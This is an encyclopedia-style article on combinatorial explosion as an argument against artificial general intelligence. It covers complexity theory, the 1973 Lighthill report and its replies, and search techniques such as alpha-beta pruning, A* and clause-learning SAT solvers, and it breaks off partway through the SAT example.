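# Combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to artificial general intelligence

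## What combinatorial explosion is and how the argument runs

Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of combinations to consider as a problem gains elements or steps. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty cities allow about 60 million billion. Since the 1950s, critics of artificial intelligence have argued that this growth will keep machines from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. They say that a program that does well on a small puzzle succeeds because the puzzle is small. Others have answered that rules of thumb, learning from data or more computing power overcome this obstacle.

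### Search trees

Many problems involve a series of choices, such as moves in a game, steps in a proof, or stops on a delivery route. A search tree shows every possible series. Its root is the starting situation, and branches lead from each situation to every situation that can be reached with one more choice.

The branching factor, $b$, is the average number of options at each step, and the depth, $d$, is the number of steps. One step from the root there are $b$ situations. Each has $b$ continuations, so two steps lead to $b \times b$ situations, three steps to $b^3$, and $d$ steps to $b^d$. The situations after the last step are the leaves of the tree. With three options per step, two steps give nine leaves and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. When there are many options per step, counting only the leaves leaves out very little, because nearly all the situations are on the last level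 (about 97 per cent with 30 options per step).

The best-known worked example is in the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon used records of master games, which show about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give about 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 1,000. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so the number of possible continuations from the opening position is about $1{,}000^{40}$, or $10^{120}$. Shannon imagined a machine that works through one continuation every microsecond and wrote that it would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. That figure is far too low, since $10^{120}$ microseconds is about $10^{106}$ years.

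Shannon also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position. Many different orders of play lead to the same position, so the dictionary is far smaller than the tree, but it would still need about $10^{43}$ entries. Even looking ahead three moves for each side produces about $10^9$ positions, which would take his machine more than 16 minutes. A fourth move for each side would increase that to eleven days.

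In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed that any problem with a reliable test for a correct answer is in one sense trivial, since a machine can try every candidate until one passes. He added that this takes far too long for any real problem. Even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, could not complete a full search of chess.

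### Why faster machines help so little

In exponential growth, such as $2^n$, each unit added to a problem's size multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor. In polynomial growth, such as $n^3$, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. The two can look alike for small problems. The table gives the number of steps for each and the time they take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

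| Size $n$ | $n^3$ steps | Time | $2^n$ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |

A million is about $2^{20}$, so if the work grows as $2^n$, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only 20 units larger in the same time. In thirteen days, it could solve a problem of size 70 instead of 50. If the work grows as $n^3$, the same speedup multiplies the manageable size by 100, from 50 to 5,000. The calculation is the same for a million computers instead of one faster computer.

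### P, NP and NP-hard problems

Complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve problems grow with their size, and its main distinction is between these two kinds of growth. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose number of steps grows polynomially. A problem is intractable if a machine could solve it in principle, but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial.

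A problem can have a huge number of possibilities and still be tractable. A pack of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orderings, but merge sort, a standard method that sorts small piles and then merges them, puts the pack in order with at most about 250 comparisons, because each comparison rules out an enormous number of orderings. The hard problems are those for which nobody has found a shortcut like this.

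P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP, which stands for "nondeterministic polynomial" and not "non-polynomial", is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full grid takes seconds.

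The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. But with three billion users there are more than $10^{2{,}200}$ possible groups, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. The general version of this problem, in which the group size is part of the input, is called Clique.

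Clique is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The same is true of the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest tour through a list of cities) and satisfiability (find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). Whether any such algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives the usual reasons. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for some NP-hard problem and failed, and it would be surprising if one algorithm solved every problem in NP. Neither reason is a proof. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he explains that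 he had gone down from 97 to 95 and came back up a point in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which had lowered his confidence, also affects how these problems should be described. Researchers had built many results on the hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, needs fully exponential time, meaning $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where the exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model found without human input. It is therefore safer to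 say that NP-hard problems probably need more than polynomial time, since "exponential" is too strong for some of them.

None of this speeds up any actual computation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm never beats exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input of that size.

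### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. A typical input, or the one at hand, may be much easier. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates this with two sorting methods. In the worst case, quicksort takes about $n^2$ steps and merge sort about $n \log n$, and an attacker who controls the input can force quicksort's worst case. Programmers still use quicksort because it is usually faster on ordinary data.

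The gap can be far wider for NP-hard problems. Programs have found exact shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible tours for that many has more than 386,000 digits. The essay also quotes a 2012 report by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program translated a satellite-scheduling task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables. The program then found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time, without backtracking. Fortnow therefore thinks that P ≠ NP could be true and solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

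The NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem also concerns finding the exact shortest route. By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

These workarounds have limits. For Clique, even finding a group within a fixed factor of the largest size is NP-hard. Some problems also seem to be hard in the typical case. Encryption relies on such problems, because a code that eavesdroppers could usually break would not be secure.

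### The argument in premises

The general argument from combinatorial explosion to the impossibility of AGI goes like this:

1. A generally intelligent machine would have to solve problems of a certain kind.
2. In problems of that kind, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
3. No physical machine can keep up with that growth.
4. So no machine will be generally intelligent.

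Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, as the pack of cards showed. Shannon mentions Nim, a game for which the same holds. Players take matches from piles, and one can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column, so nobody needs to search the game's tree. To reach premise 3, a critic has to add that the machine must go through a large share of the possibilities or use comparable resources in some other way.

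If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness fills this gap, but only for exact answers in the worst case. Premise 1 then becomes doubtful, because it now requires a generally intelligent machine to give such answers. If premise 1 requires less of the machine, it is easy to accept, but premise 3 needs a new defence. The argument succeeds only if both premises are true of the same problems.

The versions in circulation differ in what they take to explode, and also in how much they conclude.

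| Form | What explodes | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sequences of moves or steps | Not by this method |
| Relevance | Facts that might bear on a decision | Not by explicit rules; for some critics, not at all |
| Simulation | The computation needed to copy a brain or rerun evolution | Not by this method |
| Learning | Candidate programs, or the data needed to choose among them | Impossible in practice |
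| Self-improvement | The cost of each further gain in intelligence | Not far beyond humans |

James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research belongs in the first row, and a theorem that Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024 belongs in the fourth. The last column matters because different evidence counts against each conclusion. A single working AGI would refute "impossible", but it would not count against "not by this method" if its builders had used another method. Machines as intelligent as people would not refute "not far beyond humans", however many there were.

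### Why people escape

Humans are generally intelligent by definition, since AGI is defined by the human standard, and their brains are physical objects of limited size and speed. An argument that rules out general intelligence in every physical system would rule out people, so it must contain a mistake. *P* ≠ *NP* gives no basis for distinguishing brains from machines. Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, says it would limit all classical digital computation and might plausibly apply to human brains as well.

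Chess gives some idea of how people escape combinatorial explosion. Shannon reports an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One master examined 16 variations, the longest nine single moves deep, and considered 44 positions in all. A full search to three moves for each side would have covered about a billion. In Shannon's explanation, a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, sees that the position resembles one of them, and calculates only the lines that the resemblance suggests. This method does not produce perfect chess and may miss the best move, but it does not require solving the problem that takes $10^{106}$ years.

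A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why a machine could not also get by on 44 positions. Perhaps brains do something that no computer can, but then the defender has to say what it is, and the argument no longer rests on the number of combinations. A more promising reply is that evolution carried out the huge search over billions of years, and that engineers lack the resources to repeat it and cannot find an easier way to its result. On this view, the explosion is an obstacle to building an intelligent system rather than to running one. The defender could also concede that machines will escape the explosion as people did, and claim only that they will then stall at about the human level.

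## The objection from search, 1950 to 1973

The founders of AI research knew about combinatorial explosion before they had working programs. Shannon calculated his figure of $10^{120}$ to explain why a chess machine would have to settle for good moves instead of perfect ones. Through the 1950s, researchers treated the explosion as a constraint to design around. Around 1970 it became an objection to the field itself. By then, several methods that were expected to overcome it had disappointed, and funders had begun to ask why.

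### Search as the first problem of AI

In 1961 Minsky divided the subject into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He began with search because a computer can look for a solution even when its programmer has no idea how to solve the problem. The next three areas are largely ways to shrink the search. Pattern recognition lets a program apply each method only to the problems it suits, learning directs the program towards what worked before, and planning replaces the original search with a shorter one. Induction, by which Minsky meant building models of the environment, was for machines that had to handle many kinds of problem. Even checkers, which has far fewer possibilities than chess, would take about $10^{40}$ move choices to search in full, and he did not expect better hardware alone to make searches of that size feasible.

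Minsky pointed out that a program which merely counted the pieces would play devastating chess if it could look 20 levels ahead, where a level is one move by one player. The largest computers of the day could look about six levels ahead. With 30 options per move, going from six levels to 20 multiplies the number of positions by about $5 \times 10^{20}$. A programmer therefore gains more by improving how the program evaluates positions, or how it chooses which moves to examine, than by using a larger computer.

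Learning seemed to offer another way around combinatorial explosion, but one early attempt was slower than blind guessing. R. M. Friedberg's machine generated random 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer and ran them on simple tasks, such as combining two bits. After each success, it made the instructions in the successful program more likely to appear again. The machine learned a few very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as blind guessing would have. Minsky argued that instructions work in groups, so rewarding them one at a time teaches little. Changing a single instruction also tends to make either no difference or a very large one, so the learner can't improve gradually. He thought a learning machine would need a graded series of problems, each within reach of the methods it had learned from earlier ones.

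### Why general theorem provers stalled

Theorem proving was the most ambitious attempt at a general method. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about all or some members of a class. Its completeness theorem guarantees that every valid statement has a finite proof, so a program that keeps deriving whatever follows from its axioms will eventually reach any theorem. If the axioms describe roads, blocks or chemicals, the same program can in principle solve practical problems about them, with no special method for each subject.

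A program can use each conclusion it draws to draw more. Suppose it starts with ten statements and has one rule of inference, which combines two statements into a third. The ten statements form 45 pairs. If every pair yields something new, the program has 55 statements after one round, 1,540 after two, about 1.2 million after three and about 700 billion after four. The fourth round takes about 600,000 times as much work as the third, so even a computer a thousand times faster could not finish it in the time the third round took. In practice most pairs yield nothing, but each new statement can still combine with all the others. Resolution, the rule that many provers adopted in the 1960s, also combines statements in pairs.

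Working backwards from the theorem helps less than one might hope. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s, proved theorems in the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem from which the target would follow in a single step. If it found only an unproved statement from which the target would follow, it added that statement to a list of subproblems to try later. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried several heuristics, including one that picked out subproblems that seemed easier and one that removed statements that were probably false. Minsky reports that none of these, alone or together, made the program much more efficient overall.

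The logician Hao Wang then weakened the case for heuristics by showing that an exhaustive procedure could prove the same theorems with far less computing and was guaranteed to succeed. Minsky replied that Wang's procedure could not use earlier results, so its performance would degrade rapidly on more complex problems. He added that no exhaustive procedure settles every case in first-order logic. A program can eventually prove any theorem there, but it may run forever on a statement that is not a theorem. Minsky expected a program for real mathematics to need both approaches. He saw the practical task as delaying "the apparently inevitable exponential growth of search trees".

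### Lighthill's case

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council received a growing number of requests to fund AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and correspondence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers that he spent 39 full days on it. The council published the survey with replies in 1973, and the collection is available as *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

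Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system, and category B, which he called "building robots", was the work that claimed to join them. He thought A and C had made respectable progress and B very little. He identified a general cause of the field's disappointments in the failure to recognise what combinatorial explosion implied. He called the explosion a "general obstacle to the construction of a self-organising system" with a large knowledge base, because the number of ways to group items of knowledge grows explosively as items are added. A hundred facts form 161,700 groups of three, and 10,000 facts form about 170 billion. The number of groups of three grows only polynomially, but if groups can be of any size, the growth is exponential, and a hundred facts form about $10^{30}$ groups.

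His evidence came from several parts of the field:

- **Theorem proving.** The people most involved told him that the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain in computer power.
- **General problem solvers.** Programs meant for many kinds of problem had interested psychologists, but they always did poorly on actual problems.
- **Speech.** A machine could improve by hearing more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.
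- **Language.** Terry Winograd's much-admired program could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top. Lighthill observed that even this took a large computer, very sophisticated programming and a good deal of patience, and he expected the explosion to oppose any extension to a much wider subject.
- **Chess.** After some 25 years of work, the best programs played like a good county club player, and masters beat them easily.

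Researchers already had heuristics as an answer to the explosion, but Lighthill objected that the intelligence in a heuristic program was human. He defined such a program as one that stores a large amount of knowledge from human experience of the problem. A chess program, for instance, chose its moves with a formula for scoring positions that people had built from their own understanding of chess. The machine contributed speed and reliability. He admired DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer readings, because it too relied on human knowledge, in this case its builders' detailed study of how structures relate to readings.

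Together these observations make a stronger argument than the bare appeal to large numbers:

1. A program without knowledge of its subject has to try combinations, and as the subject grows their number outruns any computer.
2. The programs that escape do so because people have put in detailed knowledge of the subject.
3. Knowledge put in for one subject does little for another.
4. A program that had to gather its own knowledge over a wide field would meet the explosion again while learning.
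5. So this kind of research will not produce a general-purpose problem solver.

The first two steps fit the record of the time very well. The third was a fair summary of experience, though Lighthill gave no argument that it must always hold. The fourth is the most important to the argument but had the least support, mainly the speech recognisers and a remark that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already a partial counterexample. Minsky had described it in 1961 as matching average human ability, and it adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula, although Samuel had chosen what the formula measured.

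Lighthill reported a general view among students of this work that it was unrealistic to expect general, self-organising systems with large knowledge bases in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. In one passage he went a little further and suggested that software "may" never reproduce the nervous system's capacity to organise itself. In the terms of the table above, his conclusion was "not by this method", and he limited it to the twentieth century.

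### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the main reply. He considered the explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B, and said that AI researchers had understood it for years. He wrote that AI would be a dull subject if computers could achieve intelligence by crunching through huge searches at random. He also thought it irrelevant that people supplied the heuristics, since one of the field's aims was to find out how to express knowledge so that a machine could use it. Lighthill's doubts that heuristics would ever cope with very large knowledge bases seemed to him "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know.

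That last reply also applies to the optimists, because if nobody could know, neither could they. Sutherland admitted that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics. But he saw reason for patience, since a handful of scientists had been at work for 25 years, while evolution had taken a million years to produce human intelligence.

John McCarthy, who had invented the programming language LISP and led AI research at Stanford, objected to Lighthill's use of the word "heuristic". McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says that the word ordinarily means a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion, and that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning. The definition matters because if a heuristic is stored human experience by definition, as Lighthill had it, then a program that relies on heuristics must get its intelligence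 from people. On McCarthy's definition, a heuristic is anything that cuts the search down, whatever its source, so a machine might find one for itself. Almost no machine did in 1973, so Lighthill described current practice correctly but treated it as part of the word's definition.

McCarthy also corrected the account of chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play rather than by misjudging the position at its end, so choosing which branches to search mattered even more than the scoring formula. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He sharply criticized colleagues who had invented a general scheme for intelligence and then published predictions based on it, though he thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate in the end. He had been too optimistic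 himself, and lost a £250 bet on the progress of chess programs by 1978 when the chess master David Levy won his match that year against the leading program.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly sided with Lighthill. He agreed that understanding ordinary text was a prime example of the combinatorial explosion. He described heuristics as guesses about where to look that are usually sensible and sometimes wrong, such as going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. He thought the open question was whether any general principles govern such guesses. He knew of one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about guided search, and doubted that there were many more.

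The other two contributors hardly discussed the explosion. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh scientist who valued AI mainly for what it could teach psychology, supported Lighthill with reservations. Donald Michie, who had founded machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their opinions. Michie also listed results the survey had omitted, including methods for pruning search trees and theorems about heuristic search. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test a theory of flight.

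In June 1973, Lighthill continued the argument in public against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London (BBC, *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, 1973). McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He thought Lighthill had overlooked this idea of the field rather than rejected it.

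### How the forecasts fared

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Martin Lam (1990), a former civil servant, went through Lighthill's judgements one by one and thought Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Lighthill held a similar view. Agar cites a 1986 interview with him headlined "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". The assessment changes considerably when made a decade later, and again a quarter of a century after that.

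| Lighthill's judgement | By 2000 | Would it hold now? |
|---|---|---|
| No general system that learns over a large knowledge base in the twentieth century | Held | No |
| The explosion blocks conversation beyond very small worlds | Held | No |
| Machines can learn to recognise only tiny spoken vocabularies | Failed | No |
| Handwriting is "completely out of reach" | Failed for postcodes and cheques | No |
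| Machine translation is unlikely to be versatile enough to sell | Failed, though people had to correct the output | No |
| The 1970s are too early for programs that write teaching material | Held | He spoke only of the 1970s; programs do it now |
| Robots have negligible hope of approaching human hand-eye coordination | Held | Doubtful |
| Progress will come from specialised work, and AI will split up | Half right | No |

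Lighthill's speech forecast is the clearest test of his reasoning, because he based it on the combinatorial explosion. In 1990 Lam still found no product on the market that recognised continuous speech, and thought the forecast sound. By 1997 customers could buy a program that took dictation at normal speaking speed, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Such programs had learned from recordings of many speakers, a technique Lighthill had thought feasible only for a small vocabulary such as the digits.

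In translation, by contrast, the European Commission was by 1990 using a program called Systran, which gave a reasonable idea of what an official document meant. According to Lam, it owed little to AI and much to ever-growing dictionaries that people compiled. The expert systems of the 1980s also fit Lighthill's view. XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, and its companion program together used roughly 20,000 to 30,000 rules about that one job. Lam thought Lighthill had underestimated how far such knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion, but people were still supplying it. Programs in the logic language Prolog could still bog down when they had many axioms to search.

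So until the 1990s the evidence mostly favoured the second step of Lighthill's argument, that success came from knowledge people put in. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, have since overturned the third and fourth steps. One model can converse, translate and write programs on almost any subject, and nobody had to encode its knowledge subject by subject. The text is a record of human experience, as Lighthill might have pointed out, but he had argued that a machine could not organise such a record for itself on a large scale. Game programs that train only by playing against themselves learn without such a record.

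His main forecast still came true, since it covered only the twentieth century. In his explanation, he correctly argued that blind search fails and that guidance has to come from somewhere, but he wrongly expected that people would have to keep providing it by hand.

### The effect on British funding

Many accounts blame Lighthill for what followed in Britain. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's modern records archivist, writes in the short history *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly as a result". The introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in the British academic establishment, including the funding body, that lasted almost a decade. Some of the field's own forecasts therefore had less chance of coming true in Britain. The cut cannot explain why Lighthill's forecasts held in other countries. Michie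 estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one, and it produced no general problem solver by 2000 either.

It is harder to say how much of the decline the report caused. Agar shows that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance, so some of the doubts predated his report. Money was also a factor, as Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC-10, when the council was already worried about results. Michie's department was also quarrelling over administration and access to machines, and Gregory had left it in 1970. Even Sutherland, who argued for more support, wrote that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

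Lam, who had sat on a government research board, suggests how the report could have had such an effect on people who never read it. He compared the board to a jury, whose members often have no firm view until somebody offers a strong one. A general impression that Lighthill was against AI could settle decisions that could otherwise have gone either way. If so, the details of the combinatorial explosion argument may have had very little effect on funding. Agar attributes Lighthill's hostility toward category B to his career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems.

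Lighthill denied having done harm. In a 1982 letter he claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university reorganised the work and sidelined Michie. Official support returned at about that time, after Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project and Britain responded with the Alvey Programme. In October 1982 Needham, who had agreed with most of Lighthill's report, co-wrote a new report on British AI that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

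## The reply from heuristics and problem structure

Sutherland's answer to Lighthill was that AI had never meant running huge random searches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned that answer into a theory of intelligence in their Turing Award lecture of October 1975, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They agreed with the critics that every method of generating solutions carries a threat of exponential explosion, but they argued that this threat is the reason intelligence is needed, and that a system is intelligent to the extent that it avoids the search.

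### The heuristic search hypothesis

Newell and Simon defined a problem as a test that recognises a solution plus a generator that produces candidates. In Sudoku, the test is the set of rules for a finished grid, and a generator might write digits into empty squares. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that any system that works with symbols, whether a computer or a person, solves problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test. They offered this as a generalisation from twenty years of experiments, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and did not claim to have proved it.

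Since time is limited, the order in which the generator produces candidates matters a great deal. Intelligence, in their words, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". If solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no method can beat any other except by luck. Wise choices are possible only if the space of candidates contains some pattern, the system can detect it, and the generator behaves differently as a result.

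School algebra fully meets these conditions. To solve $7x + 2 = 3x + 14$, a simple generator could try numbers until one fits. A better generator compares the equation with the form of a solution, which has $x$ on the left and a number on the right, and removes the differences. It subtracts $3x$ from both sides, then subtracts 2, then divides by 4 to get $x = 3$. The search tree has a branching factor of one, so the number of paths does not grow with depth.

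Chess is less orderly, but Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time sometimes explored a million or more. They concluded that the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. A hard problem is one that would take a lot of search for a solver who knew too little.

They thought that, outside very orderly cases such as algebra, a selective generator lowers the branching factor but the explosion is "only postponed". They called the general techniques for managing search "weak methods", because researchers use them when nobody knows enough about a problem to avoid searching. Three of these methods show how far the explosion can be postponed.

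### Alpha-beta pruning and Deep Blue

Alpha-beta pruning searches a game tree without examining all of it. Suppose a program playing White has established that one move leaves it a pawn ahead after Black's best reply. It turns to a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. The program can now drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because Black would choose the queen or something better, which makes the second move worse than the first. The program still makes the same choice as it would after a full search.

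The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had looked at the losing move first, it would have had no better result to compare it with and would have had to examine every reply. With perfect ordering, the best move always comes first, and one can work out the minimum number of positions the program needs. Take 35 legal moves per position, a common estimate for chess, and a search of six levels, three moves for each side. A full search has $35^6$ leaves, or about 1.84 billion. To settle the value of the best line, the program has to establish two facts:

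- White can do at least this well. This takes one good move at each of White's three turns and every reply at each of Black's, which gives $35^3 = 42{,}875$ leaves.
- White cannot do better. This takes every move at White's turns and one good reply at each of Black's, which gives another 42,875.

The end of the best line belongs to both sets, so the total is $2 \times 35^3 - 1$, or 85,749 leaves, about 1/21,000 of the full tree. If the moves are searched in random order, the count is roughly nine million. A program that already had the perfect order would not need to search, but rules that take little compute come fairly close to that order, such as trying captures first, or moves that recently refuted similar lines.

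Newell and Simon knew about alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs had used since about 1958, and still doubted that fast search would produce good chess, a hope they described as "periodically ignited in some human breasts". In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. The machine could examine up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a full search of twelve levels would take more than 500 years, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would take about 18 seconds. Deep Blue had about three minutes for a typical move and reached about twelve levels, with extra depth in lines that looked critical. It needed its fast hardware to win, but without pruning the same hardware would have searched only about half as deep.

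Deep Blue also needed a way to judge the positions where its search stopped. Its designers wrote a scoring formula with about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and a grandmaster helped tune it. This fits Lighthill's description of a heuristic as stored human experience. Because Deep Blue relied on this formula, its success did not carry over to subjects where nobody could write one. In Go, where positions are much harder to score by hand, programs stayed far below the best players until AlphaGo, which learned how to evaluate positions.

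### A* and the cost of a poor estimate

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route from a start to a goal. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968. Their theorem about guided search is the one Needham mentioned in his comments on Lighthill's report. For every partial route, A* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total.

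On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a good estimate of the distance left. Suppose the coast road reaches a junction after 40 km, with 100 km left in a straight line, for a total of 140 km. The valley road reaches one after 30 km, with 130 km left, for a total of 160 km. A* extends the coast road first. If that road then winds, so that its next junction is 90 km from the start by road with 80 km left in a straight line, its total rises to 170 km and A* switches to the valley road.

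A* always finds a shortest route if its estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road between two points can be shorter. A* stops when the route with the lowest total, meaning distance so far plus estimated distance remaining, already ends at the destination. The other routes' totals are at least as high and never overestimate their full lengths, so none of them can turn out shorter.

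The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes, which depends on the quality of the estimate. A puzzle might have a 30-step solution, with three ways forward at each step and no remedy for a wrong step except undoing it. With a perfect estimate, A* goes straight to the goal. With an estimate of zero everywhere, it faces up to $3^{30}$ sequences, about 200 trillion. A sequence that goes wrong at the start and continues for $e$ steps is $30 + e$ steps from the goal. If the estimate is always half the true distance, the sequence's estimated total length is $e + (30 + e)/2$, which stays below 30 until $e$ reaches 10. A* therefore follows wrong turns for up to a third of the solution's length and generates about 266,000 situations in all.

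This is an enormous improvement, but the growth is still exponential. If the solution is 60 steps long, the same estimate of half the true distance leads A* to generate about 16 billion situations, some 59,000 times as many. A* also has to remember every route it might still extend, so it often runs out of memory before time. Programmers who can accept a longer route often inflate the estimate. If they multiply a safe estimate by 1.5, the search usually finishes sooner, and the route is at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

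### Subgoals

Splitting a problem into parts can reduce the search far more. A problem that takes 12 steps, with 10 options at each, has $10^{12}$ possible sequences. If the solver knows three intermediate situations that a solution passes through, after steps 3, 6 and 9, it has four problems of three steps each, with $10^3$ sequences per problem. Because it solves them one after another, the numbers of sequences add instead of multiplying, and the total is $4 \times 10^3$, or 4,000.

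The solver needs knowledge of the problem to choose where to split it, and nearly all of the reduction in search comes from that knowledge. If the solver can narrow each intermediate situation to 100 candidates, it can run a three-step search from the start and from every candidate, examining about 300,000 sequences in total. That still takes very little computation. If it can't narrow them and treats every situation it can reach as a candidate, it must again examine $10^{12}$ sequences.

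Means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon built into their General Problem Solver in about 1957, is one way to find subgoals. The program lists the differences between the present situation and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces one of them. If it can't yet perform that action, making the action possible becomes a subgoal. This method can fail when subgoals interfere with one another. Someone who has solved the first layer of a Rubik's cube has to disturb it to solve the second, so a program that never undoes its progress gets stuck. People solve this problem by learning sequences of turns that disturb the first layer and then restore it.

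### How satisfiability solvers learn from dead ends

These calculations don't show how hard real problems are. Satisfiability is a good test case because it was the first problem proved NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), and because engineers translate practical problems into it every day. A solver receives a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "$x$ is false or $y$ is true", and must either find values for the variables that make every clause true or prove that none exist.

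The basic method dates from the early 1960s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values must follow. For instance, if all but one of the alternatives in a clause have failed, the last one must hold. When a clause fails completely, the solver goes back and changes its latest guess. In the worst case, it may try a large share of the $2^n$ combinations.

Clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in their solver GRASP in 1996, makes much better use of each failure. Take a formula that includes these two clauses:

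1. $x$ is false, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true.
2. $x$ is false, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is false.

Suppose the solver guesses that $x$ is true, then sets twenty unrelated variables, then guesses that $y$ is true. The first clause now forces $z$ to be true and the second forces it to be false. The basic method changes $y$ and continues, but whenever it later changes one of the twenty variables, it may try $y$ again and reach the same contradiction. This can happen up to $2^{20}$ times, or about a million.

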